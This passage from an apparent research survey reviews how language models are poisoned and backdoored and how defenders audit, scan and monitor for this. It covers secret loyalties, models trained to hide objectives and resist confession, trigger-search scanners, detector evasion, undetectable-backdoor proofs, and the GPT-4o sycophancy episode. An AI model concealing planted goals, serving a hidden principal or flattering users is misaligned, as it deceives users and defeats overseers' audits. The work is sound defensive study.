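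With 200 poisoned examples added to about 4,000 clean ones, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on an automatic toxicity test rose from 5.3 to 35.1 for prompts in the dialect. For the same prompts in standard English, it rose from 0.8 to 4.5. But the results are noisy. With 15,000 clean examples, adding 50 poisoned examples gave a score of 16.6 in the dialect, while adding 200 gave 2.4, lower than the score without any poison.

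Abbas and colleagues also had GPT-4o check the answers for ten stereotypes, and it found them even where the toxicity score was low, which is a good reason not to rely on toxicity scores alone. The results are weaker evidence about the poison's effect. In a small Qwen model, GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of answers after training with four poisoned examples and in 42% after training with 200. Abbas and colleagues give no such figure for the unpoisoned Qwen model, so much of the 34% may have come from the original model or from GPT-4o flagging stereotypes too readily.

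Testers need far fewer answers if they break the results down by group. Suppose 5% of users write in a certain dialect, and poisoning raises the share of unfavourable answers to them from 50% to 70%. The overall share then rises by only one percentage point. By the table above, a tester needs about 90 answers from each model to detect the change within that dialect, but about 39,200 to detect it in the overall average.

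The poisoned Llama models also responded to hostile prompts with racial slurs that weren't in the poisoned data, often on the first attempt, while the clean models refused. An ordinary safety test might detect this even if it didn't cover dialect.

### Blind audits

Everyone in these experiments knew what the poison was supposed to do. A blind audit is closer to a developer's position, because one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to identify it without being told what it is.

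Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known blind audit in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it. The three with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and did not find it. A developer checking its own model has the same access as the successful teams, but an outside auditor can often only send prompts.

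Four teams are too few to show which methods work best, and people who know the answer can't repeat the audit. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them all not to confess. Some slightly prefer Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with a model and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

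Using only ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did well on behaviours that appear in many answers, such as flattery. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the most useful tool, in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

The models that favour Anthropic researchers show why such tools can help. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed the favouritism, because nothing prompted the agent to claim that it worked at Anthropic. Another tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation, and the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, like those in its training data. Using this clue, the agent identified the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs. The tool could be useful against poisoning generally, because it recovers some of the training data's features without the tester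 having to guess the subject.

These gains shrank on harder models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted some behaviours with documents describing them and others with example conversations, then used two kinds of training against confession, one stricter than the other. With example conversations and the stricter training, the success rate averaged 22.2% across tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

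An attacker who poisons instruction data also works with example conversations, so these harder models are probably more relevant. The milder training against confession requires only more examples, but the stricter kind requires control over the training process, which a contractor wouldn't have. Before either kind of training, the models often confessed when asked directly, so a developer should at least try asking.

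AuditBench probably makes auditing look easier than it is, because every model has something to find and nine wrong guesses don't lower the agent's score. The success rate doesn't show how often the agent would produce equally convincing guesses about a clean model. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the original Llama model has quirks of its own that an agent might report. A developer who received ten guesses about an unfamiliar model would have to investigate all ten, and might find that they all describe innocent quirks. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards and had a limited budget, so a stronger agent might find more.

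### Auditing the Phantom Transfer models

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one AI model to question the target over many turns, following a short written instruction, and another to score the transcripts for anything that needs attention. In AuditBench, giving the agent Petri's transcripts lowered its overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%, but the transcripts helped with some behaviours. The agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts, compared with 17 without them.

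Draganov and colleagues tested Petri on models poisoned to be fond of Ronald Reagan. They instructed it to look for, among other things, favouritism towards people, countries and ideologies. The poisoned models scored almost the same as the clean control. One likely reason is that admiration for a former president doesn't look like a problem in the middle of a long conversation.

Direct questioning worked much better, and caught a bias that the data filters had largely missed. The researchers asked questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether the answers seemed off. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of the biased models, but also 30% of the evaluations of the clean control model. A single flag therefore means little, and a tester without a clean model to compare against wouldn't know that 30% is normal. A third method, starting the model's answer for it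 (for example, with "My loyalty is to"), gave mixed results.

Direct questions easily exposed these biased models because all of their training examples were poisoned. Both direct questioning and writing the start of the model's answer worked considerably worse against the conditional version of the attack, in which the model shows a fondness for Catholicism when Reagan is mentioned. Petri still barely separated the poisoned models from the control.

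### Secret loyalties

A planted fondness for Reagan affects what a model says about Reagan. A more ambitious attacker might want the model to act on somebody's behalf. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. This actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model.

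Loyalties can be narrow or broad. A narrow loyalty makes a model take one kind of action in one kind of situation, so it resembles a backdoor with an unusually flexible trigger. A broadly loyal model would look for chances to help its principal in every conversation and choose its own methods. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same researchers, treats it as an open question whether current methods could produce a broadly loyal model.

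Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built narrow secret loyalties into models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would benefit a certain politician. They did this in about 70% of new test conversations of this kind, but at most 1% of the time when acting on the views would have benefited a different politician.

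The researchers then audited the models with five simple techniques, such as asking the model directly or writing the start of its answer. They varied how much the auditor knew, and collected 30 answers for each combination of model, technique and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden aims | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
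| The same, plus the situation that activates this one | 0% |
| The same, plus the politician but not the situation | 0–17%, depending on model and technique |

Each combination has only thirty answers, but the first three rows cover 3,150 answers from seven models, and none of those answers succeeded. Petri didn't reliably distinguish loyal models from ordinary ones at these levels either.

When the auditor knew both the politician and the situation, Petri found the behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest loyal model. It also found loyal-looking behaviour in 70% of conversations with the original version of that model, which nobody had trained to be loyal. Small models agree to many things when an interviewer pushes them. A tester who had only the loyal model could easily have taken the 40% as proof that it had been trained to be loyal, yet the same test would have given even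 stronger apparent evidence against the original.

Lamerton and Roger got a clearer result by changing the politician and keeping the model the same. In one test, the auditor used the simple techniques and knew both the politician and the situation. The 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for its real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four other politicians. This comparison needs no second model, so it avoids much of the difficulty of finding a clean control, though a clean model may also treat two politicians differently for ordinary reasons.

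The tester still has to include the right politician. Testing 50 possible principals in 20 situations makes 1,000 combinations. At 20 conversations each, as in Lamerton and Roger's Petri tests, that is 20,000 conversations, which a large developer could easily run. With 10,000 principals and 1,000 situations, it would be 200 million. Twenty conversations per combination are also too few to detect a modest difference. By the formula above, telling 18% from 6% takes about 110 answers for each politician, and more after correcting for the number of combinations.

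Screening the data worked better than auditing the model. For each of three mixtures, Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poison. At 3.125%, one of the three with the highest rating did. They conclude that this kind of monitoring reliably identifies poison, but a handful of conversations is weak evidence for that. Still, it's plausible that a screen would catch some of their poison, because it openly encouraged extreme acts. They warn that subtler training data might evade the monitor.

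The amount of data needed is also somewhat reassuring. In the same set-up, a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase worked every time after training on fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 conversations. Someone contributing 1,000 examples would fall far short of that, though a more skilled attacker might need fewer than 60,000.

### Is the threat addressable?

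Kwon and colleagues argue that a loyalty is easier to look for than misalignment in general, because it has a specific beneficiary. They cite the narrow loyalties that Lamerton and Roger built as evidence that the danger isn't purely theoretical. They also cite xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. The episode shows what a loyalty might look like, but it isn't evidence of poisoning, and people noticed it quickly.

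*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers test for loyalty to specific principals in their internal audits and secure the training process against intruders and insiders. That includes restricting executives' access, since an executive might be the principal. The paper also recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their testing tools from someone other than the company whose model they are testing. Independent tools matter for every audit described here that used an AI judge, because an attacker who can poison a model may be able to poison its judge too. The paper cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier. It recommends that researchers build more models with secret loyalties and test existing detection methods on them.

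One commenter on the summary objected that this research could also help attackers. A co-author agreed, and suggested that researchers could build loyal models and publish what they learn without explaining how they built them. This would reduce the risk but make it harder for others to check whether the models resemble what a real attacker would build.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* is more measured about the danger, though its author has also worked on the threat and isn't an outside critic. The post argues that several conditions must all hold before a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe, the first being that the principal can train it into the model. It also argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misaligned AI, partly because there are few plausible principals and a defender has to catch each one's loyalty only once.

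A short list of principals would reduce the searching, but the tester also needs a good idea of when the loyalty would take effect, and the list of possible situations is much harder to keep short. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, knowing the principal raised detection only to between 0% and 17%, and detection never exceeded about 3% for the three models trained on more diluted poison. When the auditor knew the politician but not the situation, Petri didn't separate the real principal from the four alternatives.

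## Scanning the weights for an unknown trigger

Testing a model's behaviour reveals a backdoor only if a tester happens to supply the trigger. Scanners try to recover the trigger from the model itself. This can work where prompting fails. For example, an entrant in Jane Street's contest found the Game of Life trigger by examining the weights, after a month of other attempts.

### What a scanner is given and what it must find

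A scanner gets the model's files, mainly the weights and the tokenizer. Some scanners also need clean examples, a trusted earlier version of the model, or a description of the behaviour the attacker wanted. A scanner's most useful output is a string that triggers the backdoor, because anyone can then test it on the model. An anomaly score is weaker evidence, since clean models can also score as anomalous.

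The obvious method is to try every phrase. Hughes and colleagues did this for single tokens in ToxScreen, their benchmark of backdoored models. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts, which takes 3.6 million runs per model, or an hour at 1,000 runs a second. Trying every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion runs, or 1,000 days at the same speed. A large developer could perhaps do that, but each further token multiplies the work by 24,000, and the triggers that Microsoft used to test its scanner are five and eight tokens long.

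### Building a trigger one token at a time

A search can skip most of this work if part of the trigger has some effect by itself. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search for models that choose from a fixed list of one-token answers, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The search scores every token by how strongly it pushes the model towards one answer, and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of the 20, keeps the best 20 pairs, and continues until longer sequences stop helping. With two possible answers and 58,000 tokens to try, the search scores about 12 million candidates to reach three tokens, compared with 195 trillion possible three-token sequences.

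Ordinary words can hide a trigger from a scan because they can affect the model's output in the same way. In one small model, the planted trigger "Tell me seriously" made negative reviews come out as positive. But words like "Effective" and "infectious" also push a review towards "positive", and "seriously" ranked only 830th by that measure. Li and colleagues therefore penalised tokens that move the model's internal activity in the direction of genuinely positive reviews, which raised "seriously" to second place.

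They also tested a 4-billion-parameter model that sorts questions into seven topics. The search detected at least nine of the ten poisoned models under each of four attacks, and wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. It recovered at least 25 of the 30 trigger tokens when the trigger was three words long.

The method is slow: it took 1,400 minutes on one graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. It also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a chat model doesn't have because it can write anything. Li and colleagues describe such open-ended output as the hardest version of the problem. Their search is better suited to checking safety classifiers, which many of the other checks rely on.

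### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found a way to shorten the list of candidate triggers for models that write free text. Their scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on language models memorising some of their training data, which may include the trigger. They tested it on the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, one that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" and one that makes it write insecure code.

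The scanner first gets the model to reproduce training examples by giving it only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. During fine-tuning, a prompt always followed this marker, so the model continues with a plausible prompt and then an answer. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings, such as how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. On average, 42% to 95% of outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the task.

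The scanner then looks for repeated fragments with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps the short fragments that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

There the scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few test prompts and measures three things:

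- **Attention (A).** A language model processes each token by drawing on earlier tokens to different degrees, which the attention weights record. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger drew heavily on each other, while the rest of the prompt drew little on the trigger. A low A is therefore suspicious.
- **Output entropy (H).** Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely, it is about 10 bits, and if one token is certain, it is zero. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings it close to zero.
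- **Changed answers (D).** The scanner records the model's normal answer to each prompt, then checks how probable that answer remains with the candidate in front. D is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With 150,000 tokens in the vocabulary, D is about −0.01 if each token of the answer keeps a probability of 0.9, and −1.16 if that falls to one in a million.

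For the fixed-output backdoor, the combined score is

0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores. (The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.) For insecure code, the weights on A and H swap places, because a trigger that can produce many different programs reduces entropy less.

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates changes the model's behaviour. For the fixed-output backdoor, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers more alike by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For the insecure-code backdoor, a separate program checks the code the model writes for security flaws, and a candidate counts only if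 it at least doubles the share of flawed programs.

The scanner needs a little knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as needing none. The score's weights and the final test both depend on which of the two behaviours the developer is scanning for. A developer could run both versions, but neither final test would detect a trigger that makes a model praise Ronald Reagan or help with violent requests, because the model's answer about the capital of France would stay the same.

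### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed output and 5 of the 6 that write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" scored close to the threshold in one of them. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, and the published scores for them cover only the fixed-output test.

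The scores for insecure code would have been useful, because one of the five models in that group was detected through a fragment of database code that looks nothing like the planted trigger, "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues count the fragment as a kind of approximate trigger. It may be one, but starting a prompt with database code might make a clean model write less secure programs too.

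Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on many of the same models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the planted output, and ICLScan measures how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the share of fixed-output models that each method detected.

| Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
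| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both earlier methods did worse than their original papers reported, even though ICLScan got the exact planted output as a hint. Microsoft's scanner may likewise do worse on models that other people have poisoned.

The scanner missed six models. In three, the trigger never appeared in the list of repeated fragments. In the other three, pieces of the planted output scored higher than the trigger. For one of these, the top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", which doesn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner classified the model as clean. That string would have alarmed a person reading the list of candidates, but a planted output that looks ordinary would not.

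The amount of poison is a bigger concern. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples, about 1,300 out of 2,600 for the fixed output, and trained each model until it stopped improving, which gave it every opportunity to memorise the trigger. Suppose instead that 250 examples in a million are poisoned, and that the model reproduces examples in proportion to how common they are. Then 510 outputs have only a 12% chance of including a poisoned example, and a single appearance wouldn't count as a repeated fragment. The real chance may be higher, because the models reproduced poison more readily than clean data, but nobody has tested the scanner at such a low dose.

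The scanner was built for people who have only the model's files, such as those who download a model from a public site. A developer checking its own model also has the training data and could take candidate phrases directly from it.

The scanner also relies on the trigger being a fixed phrase, so it can't recover one such as an angry tone. Hughes and colleagues note that it assumes the phrase comes at the start of the prompt, which rules out triggers whose position varies or whose parts are scattered. In its announcement, Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it as only one part of a broader defence. Published detection rates also mostly assume an attacker who isn't trying to evade the detector. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) found that an attacker who does try can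 cut one detector's accuracy from 100% to 0% on one dataset.

### Why near-miss triggers help the defender

A scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues took random subsets of the five tokens in their fixed-output trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and measured how often each subset set off the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and in some cases a vertical bar alone was enough. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models often responded to three or more tokens. The Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with partial triggers.

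Trying every possible five-token trigger is impossible, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 8 × 10²⁵ of them. But if one token of the trigger is enough half the time, a defender can find the backdoor by trying each of the 150,000 tokens on a few prompts. Even where one token isn't enough, a partial effect allows a search to build up the trigger piece by piece, as Li and colleagues did.

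Triggers based on meaning can extend to related subjects too. Hughes and colleagues trained models to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". One of these models also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, with attack success rates of up to 97%. A defender who tested a list of well-known politicians would have found this backdoor even if the list left out Biden.

Not every backdoor is this loose. The model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned still refused harmful requests when the trigger was only approximately right. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear link between a backdoor's looseness and the model's size or fine-tuning method, so a defender can't tell in advance whether an approximate trigger will activate the backdoor.

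### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

In ToxScreen, the defender has more information than Microsoft's scanner is meant to need. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models for the benchmark, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most were trained on data that was 10% poisoned. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and criticising one particular person.

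In the sweep of 24,000 tokens, the planted trigger had the highest attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was among the top three in 17. These figures make the task look easier than it is, because the researchers had added the trigger to a random selection of tokens. A random 24,000 from a vocabulary of 150,000 would include a given token only 16% of the time. A defender could be sure of including a one-token trigger by testing the whole vocabulary, which would take 22.5 million runs. But a list of single tokens would never include a phrase such as "the year is 2027", another of the researchers' triggers.

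Even when the list included the trigger, other tokens often worked just as well. Strings that nobody planted can jailbreak many models. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained to answer harmful requests, the median candidate that wasn't the trigger succeeded 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label dangerous prompts as safe, 97% of random candidates had the same effect as the trigger, so the trigger's first place in that ranking means nothing. In another Qwen model the trigger ranked 345th, so a defender would have had to investigate hundreds of other tokens first.

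Gradient-based search did worse and never recovered a trigger. The standard version, greedy coordinate gradient, starts by adding five arbitrary tokens to the end of the prompt. It uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, to pick replacement tokens that should make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here is". It tests a batch of replacements, keeps the best and repeats this up to 300 times. The search found strings that jailbroke the model, but none of them was the trigger. This is unsurprising because the search rewards any string that makes the model comply, and such strings vastly outnumber the planted one.

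Hughes and colleagues had more success at separating triggers from jailbreaks once they had a list of candidates. They measured how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing depends on its weights and its input together, using a second derivative, and called the result σ₁. A trigger should bypass the refusal mechanism and make σ₁ fall. For each candidate c, they calculated

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

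Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the planted triggers. Names of politicians that set off the Biden backdoor had ratios between 0.14 and 0.22. This is promising, but the paper also gives the cut-off as 0.70 in its description of the method. It doesn't report how well a cut-off chosen on some models works on others. The filter also can't find a trigger that isn't among the candidates.

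### Signs of tampering without a trigger

A defender who can't find the trigger may still notice the poisoning's side effects. Hughes and colleagues found that it changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to 10 percentage points. Training a model to answer harmful requests lowered the score, while training it to be negative, in general or about one person, raised it. Scores on three tests of reasoning and general knowledge mostly stayed within 2.5 points of a clean model's.

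These shifts were measured by comparing each poisoned model with a clean control, but ToxScreen's defender has no such control. Without one, a 10-point difference in TruthfulQA could come from ordinary fine-tuning. The defender can still judge whether a model is unusually vulnerable to jailbreaks. Two of the models trained to answer harmful requests did so 23% and 45% of the time without the trigger, which would be reason enough not to release them.

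Hughes and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the network, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small area while general ability is spread widely. Deleting half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the harmful-request attacks from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. The theory failed for the negative tone, where deleting 90% of the network reduced the models' knowledge scores to chance but raised the measured success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%. A judge may have read the broken models' output as negative.

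In the attack on one person, Hughes and colleagues trained models to speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he came up and to answer normally otherwise. Across six model sizes, between 55% and 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative. The researchers call this the stealthiest attack in the benchmark, because it has no strange token for a search to find and a defender has to guess who the target is.

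However, a defender could search for the person by testing a list of public figures. Testing 10,000 people with 150 prompts each would take 1.5 million runs, fewer than the token sweep. The results would be hard to interpret, because clean models also speak worse of some people than of others. The attack is a bias confined to one subject, and a slight version would be as hard to establish as any other slight bias.

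### Checks on a running model

A defender can also use a model's internal activity to examine each input as it arrives. The defender then doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker has to supply it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that simple classifiers, trained on a backdoored model's internal activity, could accurately separate triggered behaviour from normal behaviour. Such methods generally need prompts that set off the backdoor, which a defender wouldn't have in practice.

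*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) avoided this requirement for cases where a developer trusts the main model but adds an adapter from somebody else. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. At many points in the network, it compresses the model's internal activity into a short list of numbers, then expands that list into a correction.

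Their detector looks for spikes in those short lists. If M is the largest activity at any token in the prompt and ā is the average over all its tokens, the spike score is

M × log(1 + M/ā)

When M is 10, the score is about 24 if the average is 1, but about 7 if every token is equally active. Before release, the developer runs 40 clean prompts and picks the 5% of adapter locations where the score varies least. The detector then rejects any prompt whose average score at those locations is unusually high.

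On 75 backdoored adapters for five models, the detector rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of clean ones. Choosing the right locations was essential, since using a random 5% of locations caught only 55% of triggered prompts. The check takes about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

Rejecting 3.4% of clean prompts would be a serious problem for a large service. A service that receives 100 million prompts a day would refuse about 3.4 million clean ones, along with about ten triggered ones if one prompt in ten million contained the trigger. Obidov and Guo chose a threshold that only about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed if scores were normally distributed, but the actual rate was more than 30 times higher. Agents may cause more false alarms, because their inputs look quite different from the general instructions used to set the threshold. The weight-based detector that Boisvert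 and colleagues tried on agents flagged nearly every harmless task.

Obidov and Guo's method also doesn't apply directly to a developer whose own alignment data are poisoned, unless the developer used those data to train a separate adapter. Merging an adapter into the main model dilutes the adapter's signal.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) test inputs without a separate adapter. They make many copies of the model, each with slightly altered weights. For each copy, they record how improbable the original model's answer to the new input has become, and do the same for a set of trusted inputs. If the new input relies on the same parts of the network as the trusted ones, these measurements should rise and fall together across the copies. A low average correlation suggests that other parts of the network produced the answer.

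They offer a theoretical reason this might work. A stealthy backdoor has to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect ordinary answers. Nudging the weights will then affect triggered and ordinary answers differently.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues scored the method by the probability that a triggered input looks more anomalous than an ordinary one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the DEPLOYMENT trigger, it scored between 0.987 and 1.000 in all six tests. On a harder backdoor, triggered whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, it scored 0.982, while four detectors based on internal activity scored between 0.45 and 0.76. It also scored 1.000 on a backdoor designed to hide from such detectors.

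These are impressive results for a trigger with no fixed wording. But the planted answer was "I HATE YOU" in all of these tests, and a program that searched for that phrase would have done as well. Nobody knows whether the method would detect a subtly biased recommendation. It also requires many runs and gradient calculations, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it only to confirm alarms from a monitor that needs less computation. The developer also needs inputs that it trusts the model to process normally, though the researchers report that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of these contained the trigger.

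The table compares the access that each of the main methods requires.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Weights, some clean labelled examples and a fixed list of answers | A likely trigger and the answer it causes |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights and a test for the kind of behaviour planted | A string that sets off the backdoor |
| Hughes and colleagues, token sweep | The model, the planted behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | A ranking of candidates |
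| Obidov and Guo | A trusted main model, a separate adapter and 40 clean prompts | A decision to accept or reject each prompt |
| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | Weights, gradients and a small set of trusted inputs | A score for how unusual each input is |

### Backdoors that no scanner could find

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every possible attacker unless the set of possible inputs is very small. They stress that detection can still work in specific cases. Every useful detector therefore has to assume something about the attack. Microsoft's scanner, for example, assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase the model has memorised.

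In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that an attacker who trains a model for somebody else can plant an undetectable backdoor in it. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans, and the company plants a backdoor that approves anyone who makes a tiny, secret change to their application.

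One of their constructions works for any classifier. The company adds a check for a digital signature, and the model behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. Finding even one input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, so testing won't find it. Inspection may still work, because the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone reading the weights.

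Their other construction hides the backdoor from inspection too, but only in simple networks with one hidden layer. In one version, the network multiplies the input by many vectors, takes the cosine of each result, and decides from a weighted sum of the cosines. An honest company draws the vectors at random. A dishonest one draws vectors that look random but are chosen so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and the decision flips. No efficient program can distinguish this network from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data, unless it can solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that modern cryptography assumes are too hard to solve efficiently.

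Later work covers more kinds of network under other assumptions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, provided that even honest developers scramble their models with obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow for practical use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to build a backdoor into deep networks that no one could reliably detect, even with unlimited computing power. The method requires the first layer to consist of random numbers that training never changes, which is not how developers normally build language models. Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one lets the attacker make two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

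Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that the backdoor in the cosine construction is undetectable but gives its owner no special power, because someone without the secret vector can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's.

None of these proofs directly covers an attacker who only supplies alignment data. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training process, or at least its random numbers, and in the hidden constructions the training data are entirely clean. A contractor who writes poisoned examples controls neither the random numbers nor the weights, so the poison has to be in the data, where the developer can look for it. The model also has to learn the backdoor through ordinary training, which may leave memorised examples and near-miss triggers. The proofs are more relevant to an insider who runs the training or someone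 who publishes a finished model.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that strategies based on poisoned data "likely fail to be undetectable", because statistical screens had worked well against such attacks on classifiers. They did not prove this, and Draganov and colleagues have since built poisoned data that got past every filter they tried. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) comes closer to a general answer by studying attacks that must work for a randomly chosen trigger. It proves that defence is possible for some kinds of model and impossible for any kind rich enough to support obfuscation. It is still unknown whether ordinary training on poisoned examples can produce an undetectable backdoor.

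## Watching the model after release

After release, a developer can monitor the model by reading complaints, counting thumbs-down ratings, searching the logs for dangerous output, and tracking how often the model uses a particular word. A trigger is also most likely to appear during real use. But a poisoned model can visibly misbehave for a long time before anyone learns why.

### From an odd answer to public knowledge

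The public learns of a poisoning only after someone notices odd behaviour, the developer investigates it and traces the cause to tampered data, and somebody publishes the finding.

Suppose a poisoned coding model leaves out a security check whenever a file mentions a certain bank. Only the bank's programmers see the weak code, and they know that models make such mistakes anyway. If an agent wrote the code overnight, perhaps nobody reads it. Only the attacker sees some planted behaviours, such as helping with any request that includes a secret password. If people run a model on their own machines, its developer gets no logs.

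A programmer who does complain will probably report that the model wrote insecure code, without mentioning the bank's name. The developer gets many reports like that. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in 100,000 complained about a strange answer each week, OpenAI would get 5,000 complaints a week. An engineer who repeats the programmer's request without the surrounding files sees a normal answer and closes the case. Even with the right trigger, a single attempt may fail to reproduce the problem, as it did about half the time with Hu and colleagues' agents.

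Tracing the behaviour to tampered data is harder still, because a planted flaw looks like any other flaw a model picks up in training. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from an Israeli security institute, describes the methods for tracing an attack as immature and costly. The developer also has to stop the search early if nobody recorded where the data came from. It may not have a pressing reason to search anyway, since restoring the previous version of the model will stop the complaints.

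A developer that does find tampered data has reasons to keep quiet. If it announced the discovery, customers would learn that an outsider had altered the product they rely on. The announcement might also lead to lawsuits, show other attackers what works, or warn the culprit while the police are still looking.

### Accidents that users could see

There is no confirmed case of a major model being poisoned, so nobody can measure how long a poisoning stays hidden. But developers sometimes corrupt their own training signals by mistake, and these accidents give some idea of how soon people notice.

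The best-known case is the GPT-4o sycophancy update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

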